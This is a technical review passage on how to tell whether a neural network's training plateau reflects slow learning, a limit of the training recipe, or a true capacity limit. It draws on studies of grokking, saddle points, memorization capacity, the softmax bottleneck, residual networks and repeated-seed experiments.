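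For $k=3$, the solution is $w = 1/(1-t)$. With three groups of 100 bits, the relevant weights have doubled by halfway through the time needed to reach perfect accuracy, but accuracy is still only about 50.2% because each relevant bit competes with 99 others. Four-fifths of the way through, the relevant weights have reached 5 and accuracy is about 53%. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy comes in the last fifth. Barak and colleagues proved that as the number of bits grows, the share of training time that this network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100%.

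A plateau of this kind is slow learning, and it lasts much longer when the task has more relevant or irrelevant bits. Extrapolating from small problems is risky, because the researchers found that training time grew faster with $n$ on larger problems. Wider networks learned faster, but beyond a certain point extra width made little difference, so a bigger model is only a partial remedy.

### Saddle points and symmetry

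A saddle point is a place on the loss surface where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training slows near a saddle point because the slope there is close to zero.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a very small model that has a saddle of this type. Its output is

$$f = u\,v\,x_1 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d,$$

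where $x_1$ is a feature that always reveals the correct label and the $z$'s are noise. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and $x_1$ is the label multiplied by a small number $\varepsilon$, the signal strength. The slope for $u$ is proportional to $v$, and the slope for $v$ is proportional to $u$. If both are near zero, neither changes much, although increasing them together would lower the loss.

Let $\theta = \varepsilon uv$ be the contribution of the useful feature, which should end up at 1. Once the noise weights have settled, $\theta$ approximately follows the logistic equation $d\theta/ds = \theta(1-\theta)$, where $s$ is training time in suitable units. Growth is exponential at first, so the length of the plateau increases only as the logarithm of $1/\theta_0$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting value. $\theta$ takes 6.9 units to reach one half from a start of 0.001, and 13.8 units from a start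 a thousand times smaller.

The idealized network for sparse parity is more sensitive to small initial weights because it multiplies three or more factors. If $dw/dt = w^2$, making the initial weight a thousand times smaller makes the plateau a thousand times longer. An initial scale that is harmless in one network can therefore make training impractically slow in another.

In Gning and Dohmatob's model, training eventually escapes the saddle from almost any starting point, unless weight decay (a standard setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step) is too strong. The exception is a starting point with $u = -v$, from which training goes straight to the saddle and stays there. Random weights practically never satisfy that condition, but setting both weights to zero does. The plateau then lasts forever, but different initial weights would avoid this, so it is a recipe limit.

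Symmetry can cause the same problem. Two hidden units in the same layer are interchangeable because swapping them along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. If they start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and never learn to do different jobs. If they start almost identical, the difference between them has to grow before the network can use both. Researchers have studied such plateaus for decades, and Gning and Dohmatob cite work by Saad and Solla from 1995.

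A network with several things to learn can pass near several saddles, and its loss then falls in steps. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the waiting time is inversely proportional to the signal strength. If a network had to learn two non-interfering features of strength 0.1 and 0.01, the second drop in the loss would take about ten times as long to arrive as the first. Between the two drops, the loss curve would look as though training had finished.

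### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits all its training examples but fails on new ones, then abruptly succeeds on them much later in training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this behaviour in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer to fill in tables of simple operations, such as division modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap around after 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn the structure from the entries it saw.

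A model trained on half of the division table reached nearly perfect accuracy on those entries in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For another operation, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, with five fewer points, the model would take five to eight times as long to generalize.

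The model did not generalize on one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table for training. The division run would have looked almost as hopeless if it had been stopped at that point. The failure therefore doesn't establish a limit of the training recipe, and it is even weaker evidence of a capacity limit.

In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the network memorizes the training set before it learns the useful feature. The noise features are unrelated to the labels in general, but in a finite training set some of them match the labels by chance. With almost as many noise features as examples, the network can fit nearly the whole training set from these coincidences. The noise weights settle quickly because the noise features are large. The useful feature is small and has to escape from the saddle, so its weight grows slowly. Until it has grown, accuracy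 stays near chance on new examples because the coincidences do not hold for them.

Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalization compared with most of the other changes they tried. A popular explanation is that memorizing solutions need larger weights than general ones. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay in generalization to a mismatch at large weights, where the training loss is already low but the test loss is not. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proved that with a very small learning rate and very little weight decay, a network that has memorized its data moves through solutions with zero training loss towards those with smaller weights.

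This explanation predicts how long the delay should be. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the formula

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

for plain gradient descent, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and the norms measure the overall size of the weights in the memorizing and the general solution. Halving the weight decay should double the delay, and 293 training runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parity fitted this pattern closely. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) also arrives at a delay proportional to $1/\lambda$. Its reasoning is that some changes to the weights make no difference to the training examples, so weight decay is the only thing pushing in those directions. The exact version of this theory covers only models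 whose output is linear in their weights.

These laws can't be the whole explanation, because they predict an infinite delay without weight decay. Power and colleagues' million-step division run used no weight decay and still generalized, and Gning and Dohmatob proved that their model also generalizes without it. Even with weight decay, shrinking weights may not matter most. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a control experiment that matched the size of the weights. The signal just before generalization was a fall in the spectral entropy of the network's internal representations, which means they became concentrated in fewer directions.

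In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) proposed that sharpness causes the delay in grokking. They trained a small network on addition modulo $P$ with AdamW, an optimizer that takes smaller steps for weights whose recent slopes have been large. At $P=41$, the general solution was about 721 times too sharp for the optimizer's step size at the start of training. They argue that the network can't settle there until the optimizer has shortened its steps enough. This would connect grokking to the sharp solutions of parity, but the evidence comes from one small architecture and one kind of task.

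Acharya and Dhakal describe failures to learn addition modulo $P$ below $P=23$ as "capacity collapse", a failure to represent the solution. They report such a failure for $P=17$, but a capacity limit can be ruled out there. The sum of the two inputs lies between 0 and 32, and a first layer of about 33 ReLU units is enough to compute any function of that sum, including its remainder modulo 17. Their network has two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units each. The full addition table has only 289 entries, so a shortage of data is one possible cause.

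As of late 2026, researchers have several well-supported mechanisms for grokking but no single theory that covers every case. They broadly agree that training finds a memorizing solution quickly and a general one slowly, but disagree about what determines how long the general one takes. Predicting when a plateau will end would require knowing this.

### Can the loss curve tell slow learning from a recipe limit?

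A training curve usually can't show how a run will end, because runs with very different futures can have nearly the same curve for a long time. Gning and Dohmatob's formulas illustrate this in a case with 400 training examples, 360 noise features, a signal strength of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.001 for $\theta$. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Weight decay | Test accuracy at time 2,000 | Time to reach 95% | Final test accuracy |
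|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.7% | About 4,300 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 50.5% | About 5,200 | 99.9% |
| 0.0002 | 50.3% | Never | About 91% |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | Never | 50% |

At time 2,000, all four models fit nearly all their training examples and are close to chance on new ones. With a target of 95%, the first two cases are slow learning and the last two are recipe limits, because less weight decay would let the same model succeed. Nobody could reliably tell the two kinds apart from their accuracy so far. In Gning and Dohmatob's experiments with the same number of examples, noise features and signal strength, the run with a weight decay of 0.001 never reached 95%, while runs with less weight decay did.

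The amount of data can also determine whether the model generalizes. If there are more noise features than examples, the model can fit every training label using only coincidental patterns in the noise. The training loss then doesn't favour the useful feature, and test accuracy stays near chance however long training continues. With somewhat more examples than noise features and no weight decay, the same model eventually generalizes.

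The curve also does not show which change would help. If the delay comes from large weights that have to shrink, more weight decay should shorten it, but in Gning and Dohmatob's model, more weight decay lengthens the delay and can make it permanent. Trying both more and less weight decay is more informative than continuing the original run.

A plateau would be permanent under the same training recipe if the training loss were exactly zero and there were no weight decay. The usual losses cannot go below zero, so the slope at that point is zero and the weights stop moving. A loss that only looks like zero on a graph can still have a small slope that keeps changing the weights. In the division run, training accuracy was nearly perfect after 1,000 steps, but the tiny slopes that remained led to a general solution hundreds of thousands of steps later.

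## What does a plateau look like when the model has run out of room?

One training curve rarely shows why a model stopped improving, but comparing several runs can reveal more. If a model has hit a capacity limit, the level of its plateau should change in a regular way as the limiting resource grows, such as the number or width of its layers. Longer training and better training recipes should not change that level. This second condition is harder to check because nobody can try every recipe.

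In a few cases, researchers can calculate in advance where the plateau will be. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) studies a network simple enough to solve exactly. Training and test loss fall together on arithmetic tasks that the network can represent, but on one that it can't, the loss stops at a calculable floor. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) proves a similar result about placing points in space to satisfy a list of comparisons, such as "A is closer to B than to C". Some lists have a perfect solution in $D$ dimensions, but with far fewer dimensions no placement does much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The proof covers every placement, so no training method could help. Nobody has such a formula for an ordinary language model, so researchers have to measure its limits.

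### Storage

The clearest measurements come from random data. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits of information, and each sequence carries 704. Because the sequences contain no pattern, a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them.

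If a trained model gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$, anyone who has the model can write $x$ down in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. The amount memorized from $N$ sequences is the number of bits this saves:

$$\text{memorized} = 704N + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_i).$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/2,048 scores zero, and one that predicts every token with certainty scores $704N$. Morris and colleagues trained each model on datasets of many sizes and took the highest score as its capacity.

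The models memorized small datasets completely. On larger ones, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For one model, the total varied by only about 3% over a wide range of dataset sizes. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits each, 1.5 billion parameters would hold 5.4 billion bits, or about 675 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the capacity measurements covered only models with at most about 20 million parameters. Some indirect support comes from Morris and colleagues, who used their capacity estimate to predict how well an attacker could tell a model's training text from new text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the predictions were off by at most four points on a 100-point scale.

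The 675 megabytes would also be a lower bound on capacity, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. The upper bound is 3 gigabytes, the total size of the weights at 16 bits each, whatever the training method. The measurements don't show how far above 675 megabytes a better training method could get.

### When too little training looks like a full model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models store. They invented people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on short biographies. These five attributes carry about 47 bits per person. With enough training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes, shapes and kinds of data. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold these details for roughly four million people.

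The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and stored only 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures. Researchers who trained all their models for 100 exposures would therefore see plateaus that rose in proportion to model size. They could easily mistake these for capacity limits, although the models could store at least twice as much.

Comparisons between architectures can mislead in the same way. At 100 exposures, GPT-2, an older design, stored about 1.3 times as much as models built like LLaMA and Mistral, two families of open language models, even when learning rates were well tuned. At 1,000 exposures, all the designs came close to 2 bits per parameter, including some without feed-forward blocks, so the earlier gap was a difference in learning speed. Allen-Zhu and Li traced it to a type of feed-forward block that is harder to train.

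The training recipe can have an even larger effect. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures. Adding a special token before each useful passage reduced this loss to a factor of two. The token doesn't increase the model's capacity, so most of the loss must have come from the training data's format.

Undertraining also affected the largest datasets in the random-data experiments. One model memorized about 80% as much with 4 million sequences as it did with smaller datasets, and about 55% as much with 8 million. Every run had a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so the model was trained on each sequence about 500 times with the 4-million dataset and 250 times with the 8-million one. Morris and colleagues expected the amount memorized to keep rising in both cases with more training.

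*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. For several adapters, measured storage was zero after 16,000 steps on the largest dataset, although they had stored information from smaller datasets. Zero cannot be their limit, because they could have stored at least as much from part of the large dataset as they did from the smaller ones.

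Learning also slows as a model fills up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers to memorize random labels and measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. They then compared the number of passes needed to memorize a dataset with $f$, the share of this capacity that the dataset required. The number of passes was approximately

$$T \approx 12\,e^{11.1f}.$$

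The formula gives about 37 passes when the data need 10% of the measured capacity, 190 at 25% and 3,100 at 50%. The measurements stop at about 51%, but if the formula held up to 100%, filling the model would take around 800,000 passes. An experimenter who stopped every run after 3,000 passes would estimate the capacity at about half its measured value.

Basareh and colleagues found that the width needed to memorize random facts grows only logarithmically with the number of facts, and that training slows sharply near the minimum width. The logarithmic growth depended on careful tuning. When they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75. The poorly tuned runs also followed a regular law, but that law reflected the training recipe rather than the model's capacity.

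The logarithmic result is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter when the embedding table is counted. The largest dataset contained 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The narrowest successful model had 4,617 parameters outside this table, which would have to hold about 150 bits each to store everything, more than even a 32-bit weight can hold. Most of the information therefore had to be in the embedding table, which contains a list of numbers for every token and made up 99% of the parameters. With all parameters counted, the six larger datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

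| Study | What the model stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 1 million steps | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 1,000 exposures | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 100 exposures | About 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04–2.19 on larger datasets |
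| Song and Ye | Random labels | Fixed training budget | About 0.785 |

The two studies of facts agree, which is encouraging because one used up to 40 times as many exposures as the other. But the full set of figures varies by more than a factor of four, so a rate measured in one experiment is not an upper limit for models in general.

These limits also apply only to information that a model cannot compress. Song and Ye found that some transformers learned modular division almost perfectly even though they were slightly too small, by the capacity estimate, to memorize the training examples. The rule for division takes less room to store than a table of answers. A storage limit is therefore much better evidence that a model can't recall a large set of unrelated facts than that it can't learn a skill.

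Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for a storage limit in real language models by asking them 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size, although training recipes had changed a lot. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number in use, as expected if storage is the limit.

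A capacity limit would produce this pattern, but too little exposure to the facts is also a plausible explanation. Obscure facts appear rarely in training data, and smaller models memorize more slowly, so a small model might have room for a fact but too few exposures to learn it. Training models of different sizes on the same obscure facts, with many more exposures, would help separate the two explanations.

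### Width

Acharya and Dhakal found another apparent capacity limit in experiments on addition modulo $P$. They varied both $P$ and the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers represent each input symbol. The network generalized within one million steps only when the embedding dimension was at least roughly equal to $P$. They attributed this boundary to a lack of room for the $P$ different frequencies they believed the solution needed.

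The boundary is regular, but it is not a capacity limit, because a solution exists with only one embedding dimension. Represent each input by its own value, so that the first hidden layer receives the sum $s=a+b$. Three of that layer's 128 ReLU units are enough to compute the remainder:

$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-P+1) + P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-P).$$

For $60+50$ modulo 97, this is $110 - 97\times14 + 97\times13 = 13$. The second hidden layer can pass $r$ on unchanged, and the output layer can give each possible answer $c$ the score $2cr-c^2$, which is highest when $c=r$. If the layers have no constant terms, a second embedding dimension can supply them. The same construction works for every modulus, so the failures were due to incomplete learning.

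Other work also casts doubt on the need for $P$ frequencies. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that a network with two sine hidden units can perform exact addition modulo any number. They also cite an analysis in which the number of frequencies ordinary networks need grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

Slow learning could explain at least part of the boundary. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that, on one modular task, a transformer with an embedding dimension of 256 grokked more than 20,000 passes earlier than one with 128. If narrower embeddings learn more slowly, stopping every run at the same point will produce a boundary even where every width would eventually succeed. A fairer test would extend the failed runs and try other learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

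Width can limit a network's ability to do modular addition, depending on how many numbers it has to add. Huang and Li proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constant terms needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ hidden units to add $m$ numbers modulo $p$. For 10,000 numbers modulo 97, that means at least 101 units. For two numbers, the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out any width.

### The output layer

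A language model's last layer, or head, turns the $D$ numbers at the final position into a score for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. $D$ is often in the hundreds or thousands, while $V$ is usually in the tens of thousands or more.

This mismatch limits what the model can express. Suppose $D=1$ and three tokens have the output weights $-1$, $0$ and $1$. If the model's internal number is $h$, their scores are $-h$, $0$ and $h$, so the second token can never be the single most likely one. With two dimensions, the tokens' weights can lie around a circle, and any of the three tokens can be the most likely.

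More generally, a table of scores with one row for every context and one column for every token has a rank of at most $D$. The rank is the number of independent rows from which all the others can be built. Converting scores to log-probabilities raises the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities have a rank above $D+1$, no setting of the weights can match them exactly. Yang and colleagues described this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, in 2018.

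*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) uses the bottleneck to explain why some small models get worse late in training. The paper studies Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, loss rose towards the end of training. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last.

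At about the same time, the weights in the small models' heads became concentrated in fewer directions. To test whether low rank harms performance, Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained new heads of limited rank on top of them. Performance fell noticeably once the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

The small Pythia models' final performance cannot be a capacity limit, because the same architecture performed better earlier in the run. At most, the narrow head disrupted training. The experiment with frozen models doesn't settle this, because the earlier layers could not adapt to a lower-rank head.

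In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly. They trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched the smallest Pythia model, except that each layer ran attention and the feed-forward block one after the other instead of side by side. The Pythia model's loss rose late in training as the effective rank of its head, a measure of how evenly the weights use the available directions, dropped sharply. The matched model showed neither change. When they trained it with less data and smaller batches, its effective rank fell much lower, but its loss still did not rise.

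Neither a small hidden dimension nor a low effective rank is therefore enough to cause the late decline. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect Pythia's side-by-side design but did not establish the cause. The softmax bottleneck is still a mathematical fact about the head, but their result makes the Pythia models' decline poor evidence of how much the bottleneck matters in practice.

The head may also make learning harder even when it can express the solution. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, point out that training calculates a desired change for each of the $V$ scores, but the earlier layers receive only what passes back through $D$ dimensions. In five families of language models, the lost part of this signal was 95% to 99% as long as the full signal. Since the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, the surviving part was roughly 14% to 31% as long as the full signal,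 so the loss is smaller than the percentages suggest.

They also trained models with about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the head. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about one-sixteenth as much training text. This experiment can't separate the two effects of the head, because the lower rank restricted both what the model could express and the signal it received.

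Godey and Artzi tested learning separately from capacity by creating a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. They proved that a transformer with a hidden dimension of 2 can predict this language almost perfectly, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Yet a transformer with a hidden dimension of 576 learned it progressively worse as they enlarged the vocabulary from 1,024 symbols to 131,072. With the largest vocabulary, it failed at every learning rate they tried.

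The failure was clearly incomplete learning, but the narrow head may not be the only cause. Every run used 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and about 300 times with the largest. Keeping the number of appearances constant would show how much of the difficulty comes from the head and how much from fewer examples of each symbol.

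## What do architecture ablations and repeated runs show?

The most direct way to find out why a model has stalled is to change something and train again. In an architecture ablation, researchers change one structural feature, such as depth or width, and hold the rest fixed. They can also keep the architecture and change the training.

### Six tests, from weakest to strongest

Every test below except the first keeps the original architecture and size, so a success in any of these shows that the architecture can do better at that size, which rules out a capacity limit. The later tests generally rank higher because they help training more and are therefore more likely to reveal existing capacity.

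| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the model | The original lacked capacity, or the larger model is easier to train | Size was probably not the problem, provided the larger model trained equally well |
| Train longer | The original had the capacity and was learning slowly | Slow learning is ruled out only up to the extra time tried |
| Repeat with new seeds | The original had the capacity, and the recipe works some of the time | The recipe's success rate is probably low |
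| Add denser supervision or a curriculum | The original had the capacity, and the training signal was holding it back | This particular help was not enough |
| Distil from a model that succeeds | The original had the capacity, and better training targets were enough to bring it out | A capacity limit is more plausible but not proved |
| Start from a constructed solution | The construction proves the capacity before any training | If training moves away from the solution, the recipe cannot hold it |

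Denser supervision gives the model targets for intermediate results as well as for the final answer. For instance, small transformers that fail at four-digit multiplication can learn it with such targets. A curriculum starts with easier examples. Either kind of help has to stop before the test. If the model still receives intermediate results during the test, it is doing an easier task, and if it writes them out itself, it is using more forward passes.

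In distillation, a student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model that has already been trained. The teacher can label as many new examples as researchers want, and it gives a probability for every possible answer, which often carries more information than the correct answer alone. Distillation therefore addresses scarce data and noisy labels, but the student must still reach the solution by gradient descent from a random start. For parity, a perfect teacher's answers match the true labels, so distillation would only provide more examples.

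Researchers can test capacity without training by setting the weights by hand, or converting them from another network, and checking that the model solves the task. They can then train from that solution to test the training recipe. If the model stays at the solution, the difficulty was in reaching it. If it drifts away and its loss rises, the solution may be too sharp for the learning rate, as Hahn and Rofin's theory predicts for parity on long strings. Failure to construct weights that solve the task is only weak evidence that none exist.

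### A deeper network that did worse

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known use of a construction to diagnose a training failure. It compared "plain" networks, which stack one layer on another, of different depths. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a 34-layer network also had a higher training error than an 18-layer one. Overfitting could not be the cause, because a network that overfits does well on its training examples.

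A capacity limit could not be the cause either. A 34-layer network can match the trained 18-layer network by copying its layers and having each additional layer pass its input on unchanged. (A ReLU layer can do this when its input comes from another ReLU layer, whose output is never negative.) Some weights would therefore have given the 34-layer network a training error no higher than the 18-layer network's, but training did not find these weights or any as good.

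He et al. also trained for three times as many steps, and the problem remained. The gradients reaching the early layers were a healthy size, so the training signal was not fading as it passed back through the network. The researchers suspected that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly. Tripling the training time cannot rule that out, so the cause could be either a limit of the training recipe or extremely slow learning.

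To remedy this, they added shortcut connections, also called skip or residual connections. If a pair of layers computes $F(x)$ from its input $x$, the shortcut makes the output $F(x)+x$. To pass the input on unchanged, the layers now only have to make $F(x)$ zero, which is easier to learn. The shortcuts add no weights. The table shows the error on ImageNet's validation images, which the networks were not trained on.

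| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The copying argument shows that the plain 34-layer network could have matched the training error of the plain 18-layer one, but not that it could have matched the 34-layer network with shortcuts. Adding $x$ changes what a pair of layers can compute, and a plain network of the same width may have no spare units to carry $x$ forward. The ablation alone therefore doesn't rule out a difference in capacity as a cause of the 3.5-point gap, although people often cite it as proof that plain networks fail only because they are hard to train.

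Later work makes that explanation less likely. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) describes a method that sets the initial weights and adjusts the activation functions, the non-linear steps inside each layer, without changing the class of functions the network can represent. With this method and the K-FAC optimizer, networks without skip connections trained about as fast as standard residual networks and did only slightly worse on new images. Most of the disadvantage of plain networks therefore seems to come from the way they are usually trained.

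*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) gives a cleaner comparison because it uses simplified networks in which every residual network has an equivalent plain one. If the residual version succeeds, that proves the plain version had the capacity to succeed too. The researchers trained ten networks of each type from different random starts. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the average training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 for plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 for residual ones. With ten runs of each, unlucky starts are an unlikely explanation. However, the 44-layer plain networks used a learning rate ten times lower than all the others, because higher rates did not work. Since every network trained for the same number of passes, some of the plain networks' extra loss may reflect slow learning.

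### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Ten runs are more than most studies use, but they can still miss a rare success. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size on their main task, addition. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, writing the answer from the last digit to the first, with markers showing which digits belonged together. The researchers varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer in six-layer models, and the depth from 1 to 12 layers in models with eight heads per layer.

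None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. At many of the larger sizes, runs that differed only in their seeds fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low accuracy. As models grew, a larger share of runs landed in the high-accuracy cluster, and those runs also became more accurate. Average accuracy therefore rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

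Researchers who train one model per size see a single draw from each distribution. If that draw comes from the failing cluster at one size and the successful cluster at the next, the ability seems to appear suddenly, and researchers may mistake an unlucky run for a lack of capacity in the smaller model. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the model's worst loss on any token, so they were not created by exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure.

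Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues call these sizes the minimum capacity for the task. The successes prove that models of these sizes could represent a solution, so failures at the same or larger sizes were due to incomplete learning. The evidence that smaller models lack the capacity is much weaker, because it comes from failed runs that all used the same training recipe.

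The study's best evidence of a capacity limit comes from one-layer models. In a second task, a model receives two numbers and has to count from the first to the second. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. With 250 seeds per size, one-layer models of every width always failed on the longer sequences, although nearly all their answers were correct at the lengths they had trained on. One layer may be structurally unable to count that far, or the training recipe may always lead one-layer models to a shortcut that works only for short sequences. Training them directly on sequences of 60 would help to separate these explanations, because a single success would show that one layer is enough at that length.

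The counting task also shows that a larger model can do worse for reasons unrelated to capacity. When the researchers widened four-layer models, average accuracy fell over part of the range of widths and then recovered. Accuracy among successful runs kept rising with width, but fewer runs succeeded in the middle of the range.

To test whether language models behave the same way, Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and the output layer of two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They trained the smaller model this way 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0% because the models did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into a cluster near 0% and a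 cluster at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

The larger model reached that level in all 80 runs with only 10% MMLU data. The smaller model could answer such questions before the researchers reset its layers, so its failed runs don't show that 0.5 billion parameters are too few, though someone who compared just one of them with the larger model might have concluded that. The 80 runs are less varied than 80 full training runs would be, since they all started with the same weights outside the reset layers. Much of the difference between the clusters was also in answer format rather than knowledge.

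In a third experiment, on English grammar, a typical result could easily be mistaken for a capacity limit. Small transformers were trained to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, and some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule. With three layers, scores clustered around 70%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity, but they write that "few" of the three-layer runs reached 100%, and if any did, three layers are enough for the task.

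### How much do repeated failures prove?

Suppose that each run of a recipe succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true rate were higher than this, at least one of the runs would have succeeded more than 95% of the time.

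| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |

For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to $3/n$. We learn almost nothing from one failed run about how often a recipe works, which is a serious problem for large language models because developers can rarely afford to train one twice. Even if all five runs fail, the number Altabaa and colleagues used, the recipe might still succeed almost half the time. The 250 failures at each width of the one-layer counting models are much stronger evidence, with a bound of 1.2%.

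By the same formula, researchers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the recipe works 10% of the time, and 299 if it works 1% of the time. If Altabaa and colleagues had tried only one of their five seeds in each combination of settings, they would have had an 80% chance of missing their smaller bracket-matching model's only success.

The bound applies only to the recipe that produced the runs, including when training stopped, however many runs there are. It is not a bound on the probability that the architecture has the capacity. If the learning rate is too high for training to settle at the solution, every seed will fail, and a thousand failures will lower the bound to 0.3% without making a capacity limit much more likely. We can therefore learn more about the architecture from 20 runs of each of five very different recipes than from 100 runs of one, although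 the bound for each recipe is then looser, at 14%.

### Ablations that change more than one thing

Changing a model's architecture often changes its training as well, so an architecture ablation often fails to isolate one cause. In *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions*, Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues (2026) used PatternBoost to search for difficult geometry problems. PatternBoost alternates between making small changes to its best examples so far and training a transformer on them to suggest new ones. One task was to arrange squares so that the number of straight lines needed to hit them all was much larger than a standard estimate. The best ratio of lines needed to the estimate in earlier work was 1.5. PatternBoost reached $20/13$, about 1.54, after 22 minutes and did not improve in the rest of its 24-hour run.

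To test whether the transformer was too small, the researchers replaced it with one about seven times as large and gave both the same amount of time. On three configurations of the system, the larger transformer tied once and did slightly worse twice. The researchers concluded that the limit came from the search problem, not the transformer's capacity.

This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. The larger model was slower, so it completed only about a third as many rounds of search, and any benefit from its size had to offset the lost rounds. It occasionally reached a useful arrangement in fewer rounds than the smaller model. Comparing models after equal time is right for choosing which to use when running time is fixed, but a test of capacity should also compare them after equal numbers of rounds. Ajwani and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the small difference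 between 1.50 and 1.43 could be due to chance.

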